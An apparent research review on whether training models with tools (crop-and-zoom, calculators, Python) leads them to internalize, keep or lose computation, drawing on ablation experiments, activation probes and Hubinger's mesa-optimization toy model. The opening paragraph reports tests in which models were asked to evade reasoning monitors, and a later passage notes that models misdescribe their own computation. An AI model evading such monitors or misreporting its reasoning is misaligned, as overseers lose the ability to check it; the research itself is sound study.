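Newer models may need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. This suggests that models can do more computation internally even as laboratories build them for heavy tool use, but it doesn't show that tool training is the cause.

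### Why rising tool-free scores don't settle the matter

Claude Opus 5 scored 6.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The published scores would be the same if tool training had lowered the newer model's score by 3 points and other improvements had raised it by 9.8, or if tool training had raised it by 3 points and other improvements had raised it by 3.8.

A model's tool-free accuracy can rise because of more or better text in the initial training, a larger network, reinforcement learning on problems the model solves in writing, or exposure to the test questions. A laboratory can also train a model to do written arithmetic on some problems and call Python on others, in which case the written practice could make up for any harm the calls do.

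## Training with a tool and then withdrawing it

The closest examples of the matched removal test come from models that answer questions about images. Studies of text models tend to omit either the removal or the matched comparison. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME problems, but the version trained with code could still run code during the test. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) did remove the tools. Reasoning in writing, two Qwen2.5-Instruct models solved 91.4% and 85.6% of GSM8K after training with tools, compared with 91.6% and 85.3% before it. These results are evidence against a large loss, but the study had no matched copies trained without tools, which might have improved.

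The full test is easier to run with images, because a model without its tool still has the whole picture and can attempt every question. The usual tool is crop-and-zoom, in which the model gives the coordinates of a rectangle and software returns that part of the picture enlarged. Earlier work also gave researchers a reason to run the test. It had found that models with this tool often crop needlessly or in irrelevant places, so the gains from training might not come from the tool at all.

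### Separating the tool's effect from the model's progress

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* introduces a method called MED, for "measure, explain, diagnose". It tests a model at regular points during reinforcement learning, each time with and without the tool. At point $t$, the gap between the two accuracies is

$$G(t) = A_{\text{with}}(t) - A_{\text{without}}(t)$$

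and any improvement with the tool splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{with}}(t) - A_{\text{with}}(0) = \underbrace{A_{\text{without}}(t) - A_{\text{without}}(0)}_{\text{tool-free change}} + \underbrace{G(t) - G(0)}_{\text{tool-induced change}}$$

The researchers trained two of Alibaba's image models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tests of fine visual detail. (The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

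| Model | Without tool, start → end | With tool, start → end | Gap, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 → 63.4 | 41.9 → 65.4 | −6.4 → +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 → 69.3 | 61.2 → 74.2 | +8.2 → +4.9 |

They summarized each run by adding up the absolute size of each part over training. Tool-induced change made up 0.30 of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. *Tool-to-Self* paraphrases this as more than 70% of the gains coming from the model's own ability. That wording is misleading for Qwen3-VL because the tool's advantage shrank during training, which reduced the overall improvement.

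The gap itself combines questions that the tool rescues and questions that it spoils. Let $F$ be the questions the model fails without the tool and $S$ the ones it solves. Then

$$\begin{aligned} G ={}& P(F)\,\big[P(\text{call, right} \mid F) + P(\text{no call, right} \mid F)\big] \\ &- P(S)\,\big[P(\text{call, wrong} \mid S) + P(\text{no call, wrong} \mid S)\big] \end{aligned}$$

The "no call" terms cover answers that change only because the prompt describes a tool. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions without the tool. With it, the model solves 7 of the other 40 but gets 5 of the original 60 wrong. The gap is +2 points, the same as if it had solved 3 of the 40 and got 1 of the 60 wrong.

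During training, the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong answer after calling the tool on a question it could solve alone fell from 39.8% to 4.4%. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. On questions the models failed alone, the success rate with the tool went from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL, but both changes are within the margin of error. The questions a model still fails alone also get harder as it improves. The researchers conclude that the models learned to avoid errors from calling the tool rather than to master it.

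They also read questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed throughout, both with and without the tool. They judged that the model should have called the tool in 82 of 100 cases where it didn't. In 52 of 99 cases where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region.

### The same training without the tool

The researchers repeated the training without the tool, because MED's two parts don't show whether the tool-free improvement came from practice with the tool or with the questions. Qwen2.5-VL's tool-free accuracy was 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively.

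The whole gain of about 15 points in tool-free accuracy seems to come from practice on the questions. The result shows neither the clear deficit that replacement predicts nor the clear lead that internalization predicts.

The comparison could miss a small effect, because the 95% confidence intervals around the final tool-free accuracies extend about 2.5 points in each direction. Another table in the paper lists 69.3% for the tool-trained Qwen3-VL, a discrepancy of 1.2 points, which is larger than either difference between the training conditions. For Qwen3-VL, "without the tool" also applies only to the last stage of training. Its calling behavior developed similarly in both runs, whereas Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling the tool when trained without it.

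Evidence against replacement is also stronger if the model depended on the tool. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by secretly swapping each crop for one from a random other place in the same picture. On one of their tests, this barely changed the scores of DeepEyes (from 83.3% to 83.8%) and Thyme (from 83.2% to 82.2%). Models like these rely so little on the crops that training with the tool could hardly have replaced any internal computation. But Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4%. Some of that drop came from runs in which the model kept requesting new crops until it reached the call limit, but accuracy remained well below normal when the researchers forced a final answer. The Qwen3-VL result is therefore more informative about replacement, even though its two training runs differed less.

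### Computing an answer or supplying information

*Tool-to-Self*, published in November 2026, reports another matched comparison, with several kinds of visual tool. Its researchers started from one fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ran GRPO on the same data four times with tools and four times without. The runs with tools learned faster and peaked at a score of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the runs without, but then declined while the runs without tools kept improving. The advantage from tools peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and later fell to 3.6.

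The researchers suspected that the models were absorbing part of what the tools did. To find out which part, they used the fact that an image model usually receives a shrunken copy of a large photograph, which loses small details. A crop from the original can bring back the lettering on a distant sign, which training could not recover from the shrunken copy. A tool that converts a bar chart into a table may instead work from bars that are still clear in the shrunken copy.

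The test reruns each tool on the shrunken picture, enlarged to its original size without the lost detail. If the tool's output still corrects the model's answer, the question is computation-bound, because the shrunken picture contained the evidence and the tool only processed it. If the output no longer helps, the tool had supplied information missing from the shrunken picture.

They then calculated an internalization rate. Among questions that the model originally got wrong but could answer when given the right tool output, this is the share that the model trained with tools solves unaided and the model trained without tools fails. For computation-bound questions, the rate peaked at about 0.19 near step 163 and fell to 0.14 by the end of training. For questions where the tool supplied information, it stayed at about 0.02. When the researchers gave the model higher-resolution versions of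 the pictures in those questions, the rate rose almost to the level of the computation-bound questions, so the obstacle was the missing detail rather than the questions' difficulty.

### How both results can be true

MED's comparison found no benefit from tool training once the tool was removed, but *Tool-to-Self* found some. Part of the difference comes from the internalization rate, which counts questions that only the tool-trained model solves but doesn't subtract those that only the other model solves. If two models each solve 60 of 100 questions, and 50 of these are the same, each solves 10 that the other misses. The rate is then 0.10, although neither model is better.

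The 0.02 for information-bound questions doesn't correct for ordinary variation between training runs, because both models fail nearly all of those questions and so their results can't differ much. A better control would compare two of the four no-tool runs with each other. Until someone does that, an unknown part of the 0.14 may be due to this variation.

The rate also applies only to computation-bound questions that the tool can repair. If these made up a fifth of a test, a rate of 0.14 would add at most 2.8 points to the overall score, before subtracting the reverse cases. MED's comparison could easily miss an effect that small.

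Finally, the two studies used different tools. MED studied only crop-and-zoom, mostly on high-resolution pictures, where a crop often contains detail that is lost in the model's own view. Under the distinction in *Tool-to-Self*, a model should have little to internalize from such a tool. The two studies are therefore compatible with models internalizing a little from tools that compute and practically nothing from tools that supply information.

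### Teaching a model to do the tool's work

The rest of *Tool-to-Self* presents a method for deliberately causing internalization. The method uses three tools, which read text, convert charts to tables and locate objects. It keeps only training examples whose evidence is present in the model's own view.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on transcripts with tool calls. The researchers include the tool's output in the loss with a weight of 0.1 instead of masking it, so when a question is about a bar chart, the model learns to write the table that the chart tool would return.

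Reinforcement learning follows, and the environment gradually stops running the tools. The probability that it executes a call starts at 100% and falls linearly, reaching zero after 500 of the 600 steps. When the environment doesn't execute a call, the model has to write the table itself and continue from its own version.

The real tool still runs in the background, where the model can't access the result, and training uses this hidden output in two ways. One is a consistency reward:

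$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{match}}$$

Here $R_{\text{match}}$ measures how closely the model's predicted outputs agree with the real ones, so the model gets some reward for a good table even if its final answer is wrong. The other is self-distillation, in which a second copy of the model gets the real table. If the second copy answers correctly, training moves the first copy's token probabilities toward those of the second. This teaches the model both to write a correct table and to reason from one.

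After training, the model runs without tools. The table shows its average over 11 tests and the internalization rate at the end of training, for the full method and for versions that each lack one component.

| Training | Average without tools (%) | Internalization rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 70.8 | – |
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 |
| No prediction of outputs in fine-tuning | 71.5 | 0.18 |
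| No consistency reward | 73.0 | 0.30 |
| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 0.35 |
| Tools cut off all at once at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 |
| A charge for calls instead of withholding them | 71.9 | 0.13 |

A rate of 0.42 is too high to be mostly chance variation, since the same count gave only 0.13 for the version with a penalty for calls. That 0.13, the lowest rate, is also relevant to *AdaTIR*, which interpreted its lead without tools as a sign that penalizing calls leads to internalization. In this experiment, penalizing calls had much less effect than making the model predict what they would return.

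The largest gain over training without tools was on V\*, a test of finding small details, where the score was 85.2%, compared with 73.3%. But the model had scored 78.5% before either kind of training, so almost half of the difference comes from the model trained without tools getting worse. Mini-o3, which crops images while it answers, scored higher, at 88.2%.

Much of the overall gain may also come from the quality of the training material rather than from withdrawing the tool gradually. A version trained by distillation on the same examples and tool outputs averaged 73.0%.

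The model kept writing tool requests after the tools had stopped running, and then wrote the outputs itself. Its new ability therefore involves writing out intermediate results. The experiment doesn't show that the model could read the chart and answer in a single forward pass.

### When the tool does the seeing

With crop-and-zoom, the model still has to interpret the enlarged picture, so it gets visual practice whether or not it calls the tool. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCLI*, used tools that leave much less to the model. Specialist vision programs locate and outline objects, measure their distance in meters and determine which way they face, and return the results as text. The tests were 516 multiple-choice questions with six options each, such as which of three teddy bears is farthest away. The figures are percentages of correct answers by Qwen3-VL-8B:

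| Training | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | 37.2 | 90.5 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with tools | 40.1 | 91.3 |
| The same, then an internalization stage | 72.7 | 91.3 |

The matched comparison gives a very different result here. When both models worked without tools, the one trained with them scored 15.5 points below its counterpart. The gap was 11.5 points when both versions first trained on demonstrations. The tool-trained model's score without tools still rose slightly, from 35.3% to 37.2%, but it missed most of the improvement that the same kind of training would otherwise have produced. This is the "never gains" form of replacement, and it is consistent with the incentives of outcome-only reward. The model got most answers right by using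 distances supplied by a tool, and the loss mask excluded the tool's output, so little in its training rewarded it for judging distances itself.

Some of the deficit may arise because working without tools is unfamiliar to the model, not because its vision is weaker. A related version trained only on tool transcripts wrote 6,049 tokens per question when it had no tools, compared with 274 for the final model, which suggests that it hadn't learned to answer without them.

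The final stage corrected the deficit. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model rewrite about 42,000 successful transcripts as plain descriptions, with the tools' measurements stated as if someone had observed them in the picture. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on both the descriptions and the original transcripts. During this stage, the model also became better at reproducing the tools' outputs unaided, with average similarity rising from 45.6 to 61.6 out of 100. Training on the original transcripts alone, with tool outputs masked, raised the tool-free score only to 42.2%. So the model was capable of learning the ability throughout, but learned it only when trained to write the content of the tools' outputs itself.

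### From pictures to calculators

A calculator uses only the information in the call. The test from *Tool-to-Self* gives a tool only what the model has in its prompt, and under that restriction `print(347 * 289)` would still print 100283. Arithmetic is always computation-bound in this sense, while web searches and database queries supply information. Python can do either, depending on whether the program calculates something or downloads a file.

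This makes crop-and-zoom a poor guide to calculators. When a crop supplies lost detail, the tool isn't replacing anything the model could do alone, and the model has nothing to internalize. The spatial tools are more like calculators, because the final model's 72.7% shows that much of what they returned could be recovered from the pictures. That experiment suggests that the greater risk for a model that always has a calculator is failing to learn arithmetic it can't yet do. The stable GSM8K scores in *Knowing When to Ask* suggest that a model is much less likely to lose written arithmetic it has already mastered.

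But having all the inputs doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the computation, because the amount of work matters too. The prompt in Koplow and colleagues' formula puzzle also contained everything necessary, yet strong models almost always failed on the long formulas without code.

Training may also fail to teach a network a calculation that it is large enough to perform. This happened when Bai and colleagues trained their small networks on multiplication questions and answers alone. The networks stopped improving on the middle digits, even when those were the only digits left to learn, because training had converged on a solution that ignored most of the digit products and carries that determine them. When the researchers also trained the network to predict each column's running sum, it learned the whole multiplication.

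A chart's table is easier to learn from than a calculator's output, because the model can read each bar separately and get partial credit. A calculator returns only the final product, without the column sums, so a model trained to predict its output would get no such help. A model would probably learn more from a Python program that printed its intermediate results.

### Withdrawing written steps

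Written reasoning does contain the intermediate results, and researchers have withdrawn it in much the same way. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced stepwise internalization, which deletes the written working a few tokens at a time during training. This method later taught the two-layer network to multiply.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million weights, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. When trained only on questions and answers, it got none right. As with the visual tools, the withdrawal had to be gradual. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 gave worse results on seven-digit numbers.

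The method has limits. On eleven-digit numbers, the model couldn't do without all of the steps, though it got over 70% right when it kept some of them. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of GSM8K problems with written steps, 51% after the steps were withdrawn, and 38% if it had never trained on steps. Withdrawal preserved 13 of the 30 percentage points gained from written steps. Even this partial success came with an advantage that calculator training lacks, because the model had produced every step itself before it had to work without them.

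Written reasoning can also shrink without anyone removing it. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models by reinforcement learning on programming questions, GSM8K and common-sense questions. The models' reasoning grew longer as accuracy rose, then became shorter while accuracy held steady. The researchers report that the trained models also kept their performance with reasoning switched off, and interpret this as a sign that the models had internalized the reasoning.

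The paper notes as a limitation that short reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to reason internally. The experiment didn't include a copy of the model trained to answer directly from the start, which might have reached the same accuracy. As a model's reasoning on its training task became shorter, its performance on the other two tasks fell, so it may have been specializing in one kind of question rather than learning to reason internally.

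## What the network computes around a tool call

Only measurements of a network's activity can show whether it computes part of the product while writing `print(347 * 289)`. So far, researchers have mostly taken these measurements in models that had to give the answer without a tool.

### How a network adds and subtracts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without written reasoning. They kept the numbers small enough for each to be a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

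Researchers located the calculation in Llama3-8B with activation patching. They first ran the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of one component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced that component's activity with the recording. If the correct answer, 158, became less likely, or the other prompt's answer, 38, became more likely, the component affected the answer. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carried the numbers and the operator to the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position.

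They confirmed the location with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the answer from the network's activity. The probes recovered the answer accurately only at the last position and from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance, with most of them each following a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. If the answer is 158, this neuron can't pick it out alone. A second neuron that favors numbers ending in 8 would narrow the options to 158, 168 and 178, and a third that favors numbers between 140 and 160 would leave only 158. In the real network, many neurons each add a little to the scores of several answers, and the right answer usually gets the highest total. Nikankin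 and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5, from 6 + 9, together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. A model's own account of what it did during a tool call could be just as unreliable. Even on short prompts, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation.

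Such rules can give the rough size of a product without its exact digits, which would fit the close but wrong answers of the small models that multiplied without written steps. Researchers checking for calculation during a tool call should therefore look for parts of the answer as well as the whole.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Models call Python by writing code, so it matters whether the same neurons do arithmetic in code as in other formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. In every format, the model had to produce the answer, a number below 1,000, as its next token.

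They ranked the neurons separately for each format by patching, and looked for those that ranked high in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. In the later layers, they then left the shared neurons unchanged and set the others to their average activity. Keeping a few hundred neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction.

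In one test, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, and that a format fails mostly because the circuit is in the wrong state.

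The copied activity came from layer 16 and above in a run that had just found the right answer for the same numbers. A probe can read that answer from layer 19 on, so the patch may have produced the 97% repair simply by delivering a finished answer. In that case, the repair would show that the network reads answers from the same neurons in each format, but not that the same neurons calculate them.

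Llama-3-8B still calculated when problems were written as code. It got 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications right in Python form, compared with 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. But no interpreter would run this code. In a real tool call, the token after `print(347 * 289` is a closing bracket, whatever the product is. Naganna and colleagues measured activity where the network had to produce a number, so their results don't show whether it calculates one when Python will supply it. They also used base models, which had no later training in following instructions or calling tools.

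### Results the model doesn't need

There is some evidence that networks calculate values they don't need for the answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?" and trained probes on the activity at each token. C is irrelevant to the question, but in Qwen2.5-7B a probe could read its value with 99% accuracy before the model began its written reasoning.

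A probe can sometimes do the arithmetic by itself, which would make this result meaningless. The probes here gave each possible answer $k$ a score and chose the highest. If the activity encodes two digits $a$ and $b$ as simple quantities, a probe can add them with the score

$$s_k = k\,(a + b) - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2$$

which is highest when $k = a + b$. But Kudo and colleagues mixed additions with subtractions, and no single score of this form handles both. At least part of the work must therefore have happened in the network.

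This unprompted calculation was limited. In the same problem without C, a probe could read B, which takes one step to calculate, with 99.7% accuracy before the written reasoning began. For A, which takes two steps, accuracy was 54.7% at that point and reached 100% only during the reasoning. So a network that adds 4 and 5 unprompted may well not multiply 347 by 289.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested a small Gemma model on additions of three-digit numbers, choosing the problems so that half of its answers were wrong. Probes still recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. The researchers found that the digits of both numbers were already readable at layer 5 of 26, but the sum became readable only much later, so the probes probably relied on the network's computation rather than doing the addition themselves.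 They think the network holds partial, noisy information about the right answer that it sometimes fails to turn into output. A rough estimate during a tool call might look similar, although here too the model was about to give the answer itself.

### Why a readable value may play no part

A value that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model writes. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small Transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, the correct digit is

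$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, that means dividing 255 by 16, rounding down to 15 and taking the remainder after division by 16, which is again 15. The networks solved 99.8% of new problems correctly. Probes recovered $N/B^D$ almost exactly at $D$'s position in the prompt, which is consistent with the network working through the formula.

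Darade and Thorat then replaced the information the answer positions received from that place with information from another problem. No answers changed when the other problem had a different $N$ or $B$, but 99.8% switched to the other problem's answers when it had a different $D$. A route that carried $N/B^D$ would have passed on changes in $N$ and $B$ as well, so this one effectively carried only $D$. The quotient was also fairly easy to decode from untrained networks. If a probe found 100283 in a network during a tool call, researchers would therefore need to compare the result with an untrained network and test whether the value has any effect.

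Kudo and colleagues ran such a test on their one-step results. In a problem containing B = 2 + 4, they replaced the activity at the end of that equation with activity from a run where B = 2 + 3. The model's final answer always changed to match, but the replaced stretch seems to include the changed digit, so the patch may have carried the 3 rather than the sum. When they also forced the written reasoning to contain B = 2 + 4, the final answer followed the written text in all 2,000 cases.

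A tool's output is written text too. A network could thus have its own estimate of a product and still copy whatever Python returns.

### The decision to call

Researchers know more about the earlier moment when the model settles on calling a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether a response would end in a call. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random case with a call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks tested, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

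The probe may have detected something simpler than a decision, because some prompts offered no suitable tool. To test for a causal role, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the average difference in activity between cases with and without a call, and added it to the network's activity or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, with written reasoning allowed, these percentages of cases changed:

| Model and benchmark | From calling to not calling | From not calling to calling |
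|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally responds that it can't play music. With the added activity, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

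So the direction influences the decision. But the researchers kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't establish that the decision was final beforehand. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so the decision may sometimes have changed along the way.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* looked for a different signal: whether the model needs the tool. The researchers had six models answer every question without tools and labeled the failures as cases where a tool was necessary. Probes on the activity just before the response predicted these labels with scores of 0.89 to 0.96. The researchers then began each response with a sentence saying whether a tool was needed, based on the probe's prediction. This reduced calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, so many unnecessary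 calls occur even though the network contains information that could prevent them.

Neither signal requires any arithmetic. The hard questions included products of numbers in the trillions, and a network can detect from the length of the factors alone that it can't compute such a product. The need for a calculator could therefore be readable from the network whether it makes a rough estimate or calculates nothing.

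A model's choice of tool can also be read from its internal activity. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports switching 12 models from one tool to another in 77% to 100% of simple cases by adding the difference in average activity between the two tools. It also reports that base models often represent the right tool before they can name it. On one benchmark, the network's activity identified the tool in 69% to 82% of cases, while its written output did so in only 2% to 10%. The paper suggests that initial training forms the representation and later training connects it to the output, but it leaves open which stage builds the tool-use mechanism itself. If this suggestion is right, some of what tool training appears to teach was already in the network.

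### When the calculator is wrong

To notice that a calculator is wrong, a person must have some idea of the right answer. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to five models by giving them a broken calculator. They generated 300 problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and altered the results by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

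The first two columns of the table show the percentage of problems the models solved with the broken calculator when asked to reason step by step. The models were warned that the tool could be wrong only in the second column. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. It shows the percentage of results they judged correctly with no warning and no request to reason step by step.

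| Model | Solved, no warning | Solved, warning | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 92 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 62 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 92 |

GPT-3.5 often copied a wrong result that it could have corrected, since a short warning raised its score by 35 points. The copying was therefore weak evidence that the model had no estimate of its own. This fits the finding that written text can override an earlier internal result.

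Models rejected wrong results more often on problems they could solve alone, but the larger models also rejected most of the wrong results on problems they had failed to solve. Even a rough estimate can help check a result. For example, the product of 120 and 131 must be positive, end in 0 and be larger than 10,000, which is enough to rule out many wrong answers. The rejection rate dropped sharply in all five models for results above a million.

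A later study, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), found the same weakness in more realistic tasks. Six models worked through multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, with one tool call disrupted in each. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates their sensitivity to wrong values. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

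We learn less about arithmetic from these tasks, because a model can catch many such errors by comparing the output with earlier text. For example, it can tell that a fuel level above the tank's capacity is wrong without checking the calculation. Kraishan also counted only what the models wrote, so a discrepancy that a model detected internally but didn't write about would count as missed.

Even if a model caught every calculator error, that wouldn't show that it calculates while writing a call. The models in *Tools Fail* never wrote a call. Their prompt already contained the expression and the result, so a model could have estimated the answer after processing both. A model that can write out its reasoning can also redo the calculation in that text.

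### A test at the moment of the call

In the missing experiment, researchers would look for the result inside the network while the model writes a call that software will run. They would start with an open model that gets about half of a set of products, such as 34 × 28, right when it must answer immediately. They would then train two copies on the same problems, one with Python and one without, and reward both only for correct final answers.

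Afterwards, both copies and the original model would process the same text, a question followed by `print(34 * 28`. At the end of this text, the researchers would use probes to try to read the product's first digit, its last digit and the whole number. They would repeat the measurement with a prompt that requires an immediate answer, to see what each model can calculate when it has to.

The probes would need to work on pairs of factors that were not in their training data, and do much better on the trained networks than on an untrained one. They would also need to fail on `print(34 + 28`, because a probe that still reads 952 from that prompt is probably multiplying the two numbers itself.

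The causal test is harder to design, because the next token is a closing bracket whatever the network has calculated. Researchers could get around this by making Python return 852 instead of 952 and having the model accept or reject the result in one word, without written reasoning. They would alter the network's activity at the call so that the probe reads 852, and check that the factors can still be read as 34 and 28. If the model accepts 852 more often than after a random change of the same size, it is using an estimate from the moment of the call.

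The comparison between the two copies would separate the possible effects of training:

| Product at the call, with tool training | Product when answering immediately, with tool training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As readable as without it | As readable as without it | Retention, with no change in what happens during a call |
| Less readable | As readable | Retention, but the model has learned to skip the calculation when it calls |
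| Less readable | Less readable | Replacement |
| As readable or more | More readable | Internalization |

The last two conclusions should also require tool-free accuracy to change in the same direction. The product may also be unreadable at the call in both copies and the original model, but readable in all three when they must answer. Tool training would then not be the cause of the skipping.

Failing to find the product would be weaker evidence than finding it, because a probe can miss information stored in an unexpected form. In the Gemma experiment, a probe that treated digits as points on a straight line recovered almost nothing, while one that arranged them in a circle was right about 90% of the time.

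## Whether outside search lowers the pressure to learn internal search

Most of the experiments so far concern what a model can calculate or recognize without help, rather than its ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building search into the system, which they call hard-coded optimization. The trained part of the system supplies only an objective, and a procedure written by people searches for the options that score best on it. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chess programs use to explore possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones. They argue that the stronger the built-in search is, the less search the network has to do internally, but they offer this as a possibility and report no experiment.

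People can inspect and limit a search procedure they wrote, which is hard to do with one that gradient descent has spread over millions of weights. But this benefit depends on the built-in search not making the system perform worse. If a network does better with a search of its own, training will still reward it for developing one, and developers who compete on performance may drop the built-in version. If searching at run time improves performance, we would also expect developers to be building it in already. Where they do, that is some evidence that training would favor learned search in systems that lack it.

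A language model that writes conditions for a solver comes close to this design, because it specifies what counts as a solution and the solver finds one. So does a model that writes the program for the game of 24. But a language model can skip the call or ignore the result, whereas a chess engine plays the move its search selects.

### Search during training or at run time

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one of eight moves takes three bits. Optimization can happen during training, when the base optimizer tunes the model's heuristics, or at run time, when the trained model searches for a good action for the current input.

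Their toy model compares the two. Suppose an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which requires completely different behavior. Let $P$ be the number of bits the base optimizer can apply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let $x$ be the number of bits the trained model contributes in each situation by searching, and $f(x)$ the number of bits of training it takes to produce a model that can search that well. The rest of the training, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning behavior directly and has to be divided among all $N$ situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the $x$ with the highest total per situation:

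$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

Suppose $P = 100$ bits of tuning are divided evenly among $N = 10$ situations, and providing $x$ bits of internal search uses $f(x) = x^2$ of those bits. Without internal search, each situation gets 10 bits. The total per situation is highest at $x = 5$, with 7.5 bits from tuning and 5 from search. With only two situations, the best $x$ would be 1, because each situation would get a larger share of the tuning. In this model, diverse environments therefore favor mesa-optimizers.

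Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on questionable assumptions. One is that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$, on the grounds that a search procedure looks much the same in every environment. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper, called that clearly false, arguing that practical search relies on domain knowledge and that some very hard problems become easy once the solver exploits their special structure. Hubinger conceded that $f$ varies, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much search they need. If $f$ grows quickly with $N$, diversity favors internal search less than the model predicts.

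### Adding a tool to the model

The toy model has no term for outside search. The extension that follows is not in the 2019 paper. Let $y$ be the number of bits that outside search contributes in each situation, so that the total becomes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + y$$

If $y$ is a constant, the best $x$ doesn't change, because adding the same amount at every $x$ raises the curve without moving its peak. In the example, the best $x$ is 5 with or without the tool, and a tool worth 2 bits raises the total from 12.5 to 14.5. Learning to use the tool may also take some training, but subtracting a fixed amount for that doesn't move the peak either. So if training always rewards better performance, a tool that contributes a fixed amount doesn't lower the pressure to learn internal search.

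The result is different if performance has a ceiling. Suppose 12 bits are enough to solve every situation and additional bits earn no extra reward. Then $x$ must be at least 2.76 without a tool, but $x = 0$ is enough with a tool worth 2 bits.

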